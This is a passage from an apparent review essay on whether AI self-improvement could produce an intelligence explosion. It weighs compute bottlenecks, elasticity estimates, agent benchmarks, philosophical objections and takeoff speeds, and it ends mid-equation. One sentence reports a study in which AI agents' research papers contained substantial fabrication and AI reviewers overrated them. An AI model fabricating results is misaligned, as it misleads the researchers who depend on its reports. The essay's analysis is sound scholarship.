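F = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/s

F is research output per unit of time, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour, and a is the weight of computing power. At s = 1 the formula becomes F = K^a · L^(1−a).

Let K and L both start at 1, with equal weights. If s = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and the formula simplifies to F = 2/(1/K + 1/L). As labour grows without limit, 1/L vanishes and output approaches 2, twice its starting level. If s = 1, output is the square root of K times L, so a hundredfold increase in labour gives a tenfold increase in output. Other values give:

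| Elasticity s | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 6.8 | 46 | 102 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | no limit |

Epoch AI applied this formula to the software-only loop. Economists had estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and Epoch argued that a similar value in AI research would stop the loop before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates from across the economy imply a maximum speed-up of 2 to about 100 times.

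A cap on research output does more than limit the speed. Ideas go on getting harder to find, so once output is close to the cap, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when a software-only loop could still run away, assuming AI systems that can fully replace human researchers. In terms of the returns parameter r, the conditions are:

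- If s is above 1, the loop needs r > 1, as in the standard model.
- If s is exactly 1, it needs (1 − a)·r > 1.
- If s is below 1, it runs away only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Even the middle condition is demanding, because giving computing power a weight of two thirds cuts every estimate of r to a third. Ho and Whitfill point out that this puts all their central estimates below 1. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and only the very top of its range stays above the threshold, falling from 3.21 to 1.07.

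But these conditions describe the distant future of the loop, and in practice the difference between s = 0.9 and s = 1.1 matters much less than they suggest. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.9 still allows research output to rise about 500-fold.

### What the companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate s from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources between researchers and computing from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year they collected the number of employees, the average wage, the rental price of the chips the company was probably using, and the computing power it used for training. This gave them 27 observations. If companies minimise costs, then

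ln(K/L) = s · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of computing. The elasticity is then the slope of a line: how steeply computing power per employee rises as computing gets cheaper relative to people.

Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which implies that chips and researchers are strong substitutes. But an experiment that was informative in 2016 may be far too small to be informative about a model from 2024, so they ran a second version that measures computing power by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate then falls to −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that computing power and researchers are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

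The two versions disagree because they price an experiment differently. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, a fixed amount of computing costs a hundredth of what it did, but an experiment on the scale of the largest run costs ten times as much. In the data, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing as it got much cheaper relative to wages, which is how buyers behave when computing can replace labor. But frontier-sized experiments got more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share on them, as buyers do when they cannot do without something.

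Whitfill and Wu also varied the sample and the method:

| Version | Input: computing power | Input: frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, which overstates how closely the last row matches the others. Its elasticity of 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, unlike the estimate of 2.58, but its standard error is about 0.1, so it may not differ from 1.

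A deeper problem with the frontier estimates is that no company publishes how much computing power it spends on experiments. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments per company constant by assumption, so the data can't show how it really changed. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The baseline has better data, but taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the baseline described research correctly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive.

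### Getting more out of the same chips

Forethought thinks the estimates from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research. Economists usually see the ratio of labour to capital vary by about a factor of two, whereas the loop would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. Over longer periods the elasticity seems to be closer to 1, perhaps because businesses find new methods that suit the inputs they have, as the economist Charles Jones proposed in 2003. Millions of fast AI researchers might reorganise in weeks rather than the years that factories need.

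These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they do not establish a better one. Forethought's own estimate, between 0.83 and 1, rests largely on a judgement that a cap below tenfold is implausible, given how much unlimited researchers could do with today's chips. Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* notes that they have done so in the past, for both experiments and full training runs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so the number of experiments can grow even though the supply of chips is fixed. This reply fails if experiments have to match the scale of the best current model, because the same improvement makes that model more capable too,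 and the number of experiments the chips can run at its scale stays the same.

Forethought answers that frontier-sized experiments can't be essential. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against one of 0.7 or 0.8, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same decade and could have partly made up for the smaller number of experiments.

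Researchers can also use small experiments to predict what will happen at full size. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a multiplier. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But they show that a fixed multiplier, however large, raises the cap only once and doesn't change the conditions for a runaway loop. To keep the loop going, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

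Past algorithmic advances suggest that computing power could limit the loop. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents work by a University of Chicago team that reviewed the literature and ran some small tests. The team found that the largest advances could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions, and that researchers needed a great deal of computing power to develop and validate them. But companies with plenty of chips had little reason to find out how few they needed, so they may have used more than necessary.

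The other way to save chips is to choose better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this skill directly by giving AI models eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The models only chose experiments and drew conclusions, and the same separate AI agent wrote all the code in every run. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the benchmark.

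The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An efficiency of 2 means reaching the same score in half the chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn treat this efficiency as a multiplier on experimental computing power. Among leading models, it has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it took 14 months to double. A loop with a fixed stock of chips requires a multiplier that keeps doubling.

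There are two reasons for caution. First, the acceleration appears in the time taken to match the experts but not in the final scores, which have doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. Leading models now reach an expert's result much sooner, but their progress beyond it has been much slower. Second, the problems were deliberately small and easy to score, so nobody knows whether a model that chooses experiments well on one chip would choose as well when each experiment needs thousands of chips.

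AI agents also waste computing power. *ComputeWise* (2026) measured how long agents took to reach a fixed result on a simulated chip, and reports a median of 1.44 times as long as a good schedule. Of the 24 runs that kept the chip busy at least 90 per cent of the time, 16 still took at least a quarter longer than necessary. The researchers had kept only tasks on which the waste persisted, so the figure doesn't show how common it is. Eliminating waste of this size would also be a one-time gain for a company.

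### Varying the chips and the researchers

Past data mix these effects together, so Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, want experiments designed for the question. A company or funder could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers. Other experiments could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or how much of the progress in software really comes from better data. Ho and Whitfill think such experiments are the best next step but doubt that they would settle the debate. Testing at the scale of the largest models requires training runs that very few organisations can afford.

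In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still listed a randomised trial of this kind among the data worth collecting. It suggested two cheaper versions. One would use AI agents in place of the human researchers. The other would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Two studies have done something like the AI version on a small scale. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had a coding agent carry out eight research projects on weaker chips and then repeat them on much stronger ones. With the stronger chips, the average score an AI reviewer gave the agent's papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concludes that poor experimental design, rather than a lack of computing power, was holding the agent back.

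*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) instead increased the labour by having an agent reason more while it tried to improve another model. The extra reasoning helped on tests of school mathematics and simple programming. On a hard mathematics competition, about 14 million additional tokens (the units in which a model reads and writes text) led to one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agent used the extra reasoning to refine its initial strategy and did not look for a better one.

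Neither result is much evidence about the elasticity for expert AI researchers, because an agent that designs bad experiments will waste better chips. But the two studies do show that, for agents like these, neither more chips nor more thinking substitutes for judgement. If that judgement improves as quickly as *TasteVal* suggests, computing power may become the limit later, even though it wasn't the limit here.

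### Weak links

The same formula applies to the tasks within research. Charles Jones and his co-authors have argued that when an economy depends on many necessary tasks, the ones that nobody can automate are weak links that determine how much it produces. Tadepalli takes his division of AI research into tasks from a paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones.

How much the weak links limit output depends partly on what the displaced researchers do. Tadepalli's limit of about 370-fold with 90 per cent of tasks automated assumes that they all move to the tasks AI cannot do. If they stopped working instead, the limit would be about 37-fold. If they all moved and 99 per cent of tasks were automated, the limit would be more than 100,000-fold.

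A weak link is therefore a serious obstacle only while it stays weak. Jones's argument is very strong against the idea that automating most of a job is nearly as good as automating all of it. It is less strong against a loop in which AI systems keep taking over the remaining tasks, because the limit then keeps rising. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult.

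The need to run experiments is a different sort of link, because experiments require chips however skilled the AI is. Tadepalli's model leaves this need out, so the explosions in 49 per cent of his simulations occur under the assumption that experiments don't limit the loop.

Weak links can also produce a burst of progress that looks like the start of an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a "growth spurt". AI systems may rapidly improve one part of the training process and then stall, as Amdahl's law predicts, because the other parts now take nearly all the time. Some parts are also close to their limits. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

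### Scarce data and results that are hard to check

AI systems learn from data as well as experiments, and much of that data has come from the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, AI systems can make up for the shortage by learning by trial and error.

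Much of AI research is also easy to check, as Karpathy's loop showed, but feedback in biology is slower and noisier. A shortage of data may therefore narrow the explosion rather than prevent it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI systems rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming generally, but improve much more slowly elsewhere. The self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, so people who judge progress by its effect on medicine or the economy might hardly notice it, at least for a while.

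But some AI research is hard to check. Testing whether a program runs faster takes little computing power, while testing a new architecture requires an expensive training run. AI systems will probably help most with research that is easy to test, where the remaining gains may run out first. They cannot yet judge the rest reliably. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found that AI reviewers rated papers by AI agents more highly than human reviewers did, and that the papers contained substantial fabrication. A self-improvement loop that relied on such reviewers would build on some false results.

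Economists disagree about how much the data shortage matters even for algorithms. Ho and Whitfill think a software-only explosion would be less likely if most past progress came from better data rather than cleverer methods. But Ho and others argued in a 2024 paper that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data. More progress of that kind would ease the shortage.

### Better chips and more chips

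The discussion so far has been about a fixed number of chips of fixed quality. Forethought distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion by the number of feedback loops involved. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve only algorithms, data and training. In the second type, they also improve chip technology, so each new chip does more. In a "full-stack" explosion, they also take over chip production, including the factories, the machines inside them and the supply of materials.

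Each additional loop weakens the objection about experiments. In the formula, doubling both K and L doubles F, whatever the elasticity, so the cap exists only because labour grows while computing power does not.

The extra growth need not be large. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, s is 1 and r is 1.89, the software-only loop falls well short of the threshold. The loop would be back at the threshold if every doubling of software efficiency also led to about 15 per cent more chips, both for experiments and for running AI researchers. Revenue from better AI could pay for those chips, so AI systems would not have to design or build them. In the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this economic loop could in principle sustain an acceleration by itself, without better algorithms.

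The wider loops are slow because improving hardware requires manufacturing and construction that typically take years. As software progress speeds up, fewer new chips arrive per doubling of efficiency. The total stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. If it kept growing at that rate, and AI systems did all the research in the case just described, software progress would speed up until efficiency doubled about every six weeks, and the pace would then hold steady. That is more than five times the recent pace, in which efficiency has roughly tripled each year, but it is not an explosion. Software progress could accelerate further only if the loop also sped up chip production.

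## Objections from the nature of intelligence

Several philosophers and AI researchers think Good's argument fails because a more intelligent system may not be much better at designing its successor. Extra chips would achieve little in that case. Some of these critics expect the gains to shrink with each round, while others doubt that a machine can raise its own intelligence independently of the world around it.

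### The proportionality thesis

A series of ever better machines can level off, so Chalmers needed a minimum step to get from AI+ to AI++. Call the designer of the first AI+ AI₀, the machine itself AI₁, and the ratio of their intelligence δ. With δ as a ratio, his argument is:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Each machine in the series creates another that is at least δ times as intelligent as itself, unless a defeater intervenes.
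3. Enough steps of this size lead to AI++.

The first premise is true by definition and the third is arithmetic. If δ is 1.1 and AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, 49 steps are enough. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which Chalmers bases on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If AI₁ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its designer could design. If AI₁ was the best its designer could design, AI₂ will be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than AI₁, and so on.

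Without the thesis the gains could keep halving, as in the series that never reaches 120.

The thesis has to hold only for a time, and only for some kinds of system. It also does not have to concern general intelligence, which many people doubt is a single measurable thing. Chalmers replaces general intelligence with two capacities. G is any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and H is a capacity that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If better programmers can create still better programmers, and large enough gains in G always bring some gain in H, both capacities explode.

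But the thesis concerns how good a machine each system can design, not how long the design takes. At one round a year, 49 rounds would take about half a century. The user antigonus made a closely related point in a comment on lukeprog's LessWrong post *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011). A machine with an IQ of 180 may be much better than people at building one with an IQ of 190, yet take longer to build it than people took to build the first machine. Suppose people took 10 years to build the first machine and would need 40 to build the second. If the first machine builds the second in 15 years, it is much faster than people would have been, but progress has still slowed. Chalmers addresses timing with a separate assumption that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains.

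### Chalmers's own list of obstacles

Chalmers sorted the ways his argument could fail into three groups. Structural obstacles prevent intelligence from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the returns might diminish. Correlation obstacles allow this amplification but make it less interesting. For example, programming ability might explode while the ability to solve scientific or social problems hardly changes. Manifestation obstacles, the defeaters, stop systems from using abilities they have.

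Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle, but suggested that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that raised the next generation's intelligence by more than 10 per cent. He argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Overall, he thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, since people or the machines themselves might decide not to build successors.

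In a later response to critics, Chalmers repeated a parody of Good's argument suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose we train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, and Chalmers offers two reasons why. A teacher who is 10 per cent better probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain would soon restrict further gains. AI design may escape those limits because an AI system can change the learner as well as the lesson. But the parody has exactly the same form as Good's argument, so what makes Good's version convincing must be facts about how AI systems improve.

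### Thorstad's case for slower growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, concedes much more than most sceptics. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only how fast and for how long they would improve after that.

The strong hypothesis he attacks requires accelerating growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Even exponential growth is often too slow for this, since at 2 per cent a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Advocates usually assume much faster growth. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

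Thorstad argues that the claim that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate is implausible even before anyone examines the details, so its defenders need very strong evidence, including evidence that the growth would last. He gives world population as an example of accelerating growth that did not last. A 1960 model fitted the growth up to that time and implied an infinite population by 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations was projecting that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

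This is a fair point, but how implausible the claim is depends on what is growing. Thorstad himself mentions that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33-million-fold. One of the inputs to AI has therefore grown exponentially for decades, though this does not show that intelligence can.

Thorstad then gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems that remain rather than from who is working on them. A single component that resists improvement can also hold up the whole self-improvement loop. Hardware faces physical constraints as well,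 since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely makes it harder to keep the chip from overheating.

Thorstad also extends Felten's point about chess programs to intelligence in general, which he thinks grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If intelligence had grown as fast as transistor counts, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which few people would accept. If exponential growth in computing power gives only linear growth in intelligence, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow far faster than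 it ever has.

### Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad points out that the Turing example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it provides no evidence that returns stay high over many rounds. Using it as evidence also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. In his LessWrong comment, antigonus notes that Turing's computer was less intelligent than an average human. The example therefore can't show that anyone can design something more intelligent than themselves.

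These criticisms leave the proportionality thesis with almost no direct support from Chalmers, but they do not show that it is false. Thorstad's case against the thesis has to rest on his reasons to expect a slowdown.

Bostrom's defence is more detailed. He describes growth with the equation

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence requires. Suppose the system supplies its own effort in proportion to its intelligence I. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, then dI/dt is proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

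Bostrom inferred falling recalcitrance from Moore's law. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, each further unit of capacity must take less effort to add. Thorstad cites figures from Bloom and colleagues to argue that the effort was far from constant. He also denies that intelligence doubled along with chip capacity.

Thorstad is right about the history, but the first correction weakens the argument less than he thinks. Growth is singular if its rate is proportional to I raised to any power above 1, so recalcitrance does not have to fall as fast as 1/I. The same figures imply an r well above 1 for chips. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other claim, that better hardware brings much smaller gains in intelligence.

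Thorstad responds more briefly to Bostrom's remaining reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. He says that faster hardware, larger bodies of training text and improvements to the first emulated brain are all plausible, but that nothing suggests they would be large or lasting enough for an explosion. Bostrom also says that one clever software insight might be all that is missing. Thorstad calls this a restatement of the hope that the argument was meant to justify.

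### Replies to Thorstad

Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author answer recent philosophical criticism in a paper they present in *Rebooting the singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as a strong one and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's paper is mainly about orders of magnitude, so a tenfold acceleration could still be possible even if the paper is entirely correct.

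The best answer to his point about computing power is in the online discussion of Davidson's paper. A reader objected that OpenAI's models need exponentially more computing power for each linear gain in accuracy, so doubling the computing power does not double the research. Davidson's co-author replied that accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison, because a company that doubles its computing power can run twice as many AI researchers, who can work on different tasks. He imagined copying a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would have no new ideas or different training at first, but they could retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring from a limited pool ends up with people much less able than Ava.

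The reader accepted this for a couple of copies, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all of her blind spots. They therefore disagreed about how quickly the returns to copying fall, which the growth model already represents with λ, the allowance for duplicated effort. Thorstad's argument is strong against a loop in which every machine must be more intelligent than the last, but much weaker against one in which the machines mainly become more numerous. The second loop is still subject to Tadepalli's doubt that any number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one.

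Recent progress in AI bears most directly on Thorstad's claim about performance. He invited defenders to supply a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential improvement, and said that nobody had. METR's time horizon, which has doubled regularly, is now an obvious candidate. It also undermines his suggestion that exponential growth in computing has never produced more than linear gains. But a longer horizon need not mean a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI.

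Thorstad also suggested that algorithms and network designs might already be close to the best achievable. The efficiency gains that Tadepalli reports make that hard to believe for the methods in use today. We can learn little about physical constraints from recent progress. It also can't provide the evidence of sustained growth that Thorstad asks for, because people and rapidly growing budgets contributed to all of it.

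### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, went further than Thorstad in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, denying that there is any general intelligence for a machine to increase. Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017).

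Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He inferred that intelligence is always specialised. Octopuses and humans, for example, are each good at living the life of their own species.

Yudkowsky's answer is that most possible problems have no pattern at all, and that the real world is not like that. He illustrates this with predictions of coin flips. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent, which is ideal for one particular biased coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from experience instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

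(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, a rule that estimates the chance of heads from past flips gives about 67 per cent. The rule soon does well on a coin with any bias, but it cannot detect that a sequence strictly alternates between heads and tails, as a human would. Solomonoff induction would detect any pattern that a short enough program could generate. Each method succeeds in a wider range of worlds than the one before, and loses little if the coin is fair. Humans are more general than octopuses in the same sense, since they can operate in a wider range of environments, including the Moon.

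This disposes of the theorem as an objection. Intelligence doesn't have to be perfectly general to be much more general than ours.

Chollet then argued that a mind develops only together with a body, an environment and a culture. Children who grow up without human contact never acquire normal human abilities, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. He concluded that nobody can make an agent arbitrarily intelligent just by tuning its brain. Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs some experience but saw no reason to think it needs a lot. Human players built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself.

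AlphaGo Zero is a good counterexample to the claim that a machine must absorb human culture first, but a weaker one for sciences whose results have to come from the real world. Yudkowsky acknowledges that someone might draw a sharp line between Go and the problems humans solve, but says he has not seen a good argument for doing so.

Chollet also cites as evidence that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve every outstanding problem. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain, so we can learn little from the differences between them about what a very different mind could do. Einstein's brain, for example, was not a hundred times larger than other people's. He adds that someone who had studied only chimpanzees could have used Chollet's reasoning to conclude that no primate would ever build a rocket.

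Yudkowsky's strongest reply, and a frequent one, is the comparison with chimpanzees. When Chollet argues that smarter parts make a brain harder to coordinate, or that context limits every mind, Yudkowsky notes that both were true of chimpanzees and did not stop humans from evolving. The comparison shows that a large gap in intelligence is possible and makes a large practical difference, but not that a machine at our level could cross the next gap quickly. Evolution took millions of years to get from our common ancestor with chimpanzees to us.

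Chollet also argued that no single AI will build a better AI, just as no individual human could build an AI, since that takes a whole civilisation, with its books, computers and institutions. Yudkowsky objects that individual machines already outperform civilisation at chess and Go. He also cites a match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum with the help of four chess masters. He thinks people combine their abilities badly because speech is a slow connection between brains. This explanation is a problem for defenders of the explosion, because copies of an AI system that exchange written messages have a similar handicap.

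The disagreement over growth is the most relevant to the self-improvement loop. Chollet argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better tools and better tools to more discoveries, yet it advances at a roughly linear rate. In his view, physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He attributed the linear rate to bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions from the rest of the system, and claimed that no complex real-world system grows exponentially.

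Yudkowsky rejects the last claim because world economic output has grown exponentially. He broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames human institutions. Scientists' brains also have limited capacity, and every newborn has to start learning from nothing, whereas an AI system could copy its knowledge directly.

GDP is a fair counterexample to Chollet's general rule, but it does not measure scientific progress. Either bureaucracy or ideas getting harder to find could explain why progress has been linear while the number of scientists has grown rapidly, and it is hard to tell from the historical record which is responsible.

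Finally, Chollet denied that brains had ever been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times as fast, progress would be perhaps fifty times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that implies waiting takes up only about 2 per cent of a research project, which looks optimistic when training runs last for months. But even a much smaller speed-up would contradict Chollet's claim.

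### Where a ceiling might lie

Yudkowsky points out that physics ultimately limits intelligence, since no mind can expand faster than light and any mind will eventually run out of matter and usable energy. He argues that these limits are too high to be reassuring, just as a supernova's finite temperature doesn't make a fireproof suit adequate protection. Chalmers adds that evolution is unlikely to have brought humans close to the maximum. Humans only recently became intelligent enough for civilisation, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also near the maximum possible.

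A particular method of increasing intelligence may reach its limit much earlier. Chalmers's clearest example is brain emulation, where greater accuracy eventually stops adding intelligence because the emulation only reproduces the same brain. Artificial neural networks could have a comparable limit, and Thorstad notes that even researchers who study how the networks' performance improves with size mostly expect the trend to slow. If there is such a limit, a self-improvement loop that only refined neural networks would stop there.

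Chalmers doubts that more intelligent systems would keep to a single method. When trial and error stops producing improvements, a designer with some foresight can jump to a different design. This "hill-leaping", as he calls it, is an advantage over evolution. But the designer still has to find the better design, and a system at the limit of its method may not be intelligent enough to do so.

Some problems have answers that more thought cannot improve. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time on average, so an ultraintelligent machine would do no better than a child. Other problems require observations that nobody has made. These limits apply to particular tasks rather than to minds, and the self-improvement loop depends on only one task, designing better AI. If that task resembles predicting a coin toss in some respects, perhaps because nobody can tell which design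 works without training it, greater intelligence will help less and less with design while remaining useful for other tasks.

The higher any of these ceilings is, the less it matters. Suppose that growth slows in proportion to how close a system's ability is to the ceiling, measured as a fraction of it. If the ceiling is a thousand times human ability, a system with ten times human ability improves only 1 per cent more slowly than it would without a ceiling. If the ceiling is twice human ability, a system that matches people already improves at half the rate it would without one. Most of Good's argument therefore survives a distant ceiling, including his claim that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. That claim is false if the ceiling is just above human ability, even if everything else he said is true.

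Chalmers thinks something close to a singularity could happen even if intelligence has a ceiling not far above ours, because machines could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. That requires thought about 160 million times as fast as ours. At a thousand times human speed, the same group would need nearly two days, which is almost as alarming. However, most of the Manhattan Project's money went into building and running plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster physicists would still have had to wait for those plants.

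### Objections to acceleration and objections to its extent

Diminishing returns, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the weak link between computing power and intelligence all count against acceleration itself, as does Chollet's claim that self-improving systems advance linearly. If any of these effects is strong enough, progress slows from the start, however far away the limits are. Weaker effects only reduce the acceleration, so an objector has to show how strong the effects are as well as that they exist.

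Physical limits and the limits of a method such as neural networks determine where growth stops. They allow very rapid growth up to that point, so they prevent an explosion only if they lie close to the human level. Bottlenecks can prevent an explosion if they bind at the beginning, or stop growth later if they bind only after large gains. Thorstad's burden-of-proof argument is only a reason to be less confident in an explosion while the evidence is thin, and better evidence about the returns to AI research could remove it.

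## Sudden jump or gradual acceleration

If the objections fail and AI progress accelerates, one system might leap ahead of all others within days, or research might speed up over several years at many companies. Both outcomes are compatible with Good's argument, but a government could respond to the second while it was happening.

### Discontinuities and fast growth

A discontinuity is a step in progress far larger than expected from the previous trend. One way to measure its size is to count the years the old trend would have needed to produce it. If a technology that had been improving by 10 per cent a year suddenly improves 2.6-fold, it has made ten years of progress at once.

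In 2020, the research group AI Impacts applied this measure to 37 historical trends and found ten events that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the nuclear bomb, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as any earlier explosive. Such jumps do happen, but the count overstates how common they are because the group went looking for them.

Growth can also be extremely fast without any discontinuity. If capability doubles every month for a year, it rises about 4,000-fold, yet after the first few months each doubling is what the trend predicts. Whether a rise counts as a discontinuity depends partly on which trend people extrapolate. In the standard growth model with r above 1, a steep late rise lies on the curve, but someone who had fitted an exponential to the early data would call it a discontinuity.

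People outside an AI company may see jumps where its staff see smooth progress, because outsiders see only the systems the company releases. Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement could make the steps between releases so large that society gets no chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An Alignment Forum entry, *intelligence explosion*, describes a "hard takeoff" as a dramatic leap that follows very quickly once positive feedback begins to matter. Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. An eighteen-month takeoff would count as moderate, although few institutions could do much in that time.

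### Bostrom's crossover

In Bostrom's equation, the rate of improvement equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, where optimisation power is the total design effort from all sources. At first people supply nearly all of this effort, but the system contributes more as it becomes more capable. Bostrom calls the point at which it contributes more than everyone else combined the "crossover". After that, the system supplies most of the effort to improve itself, so each improvement increases most of the effort available for the next.

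Nothing jumps at the crossover itself. Total effort is then twice what people supply alone, and shortly before it was almost twice. To see how the curve behaves, suppose that people supply one unit of effort, the system supplies as many units as its level of intelligence I, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I. The equation becomes

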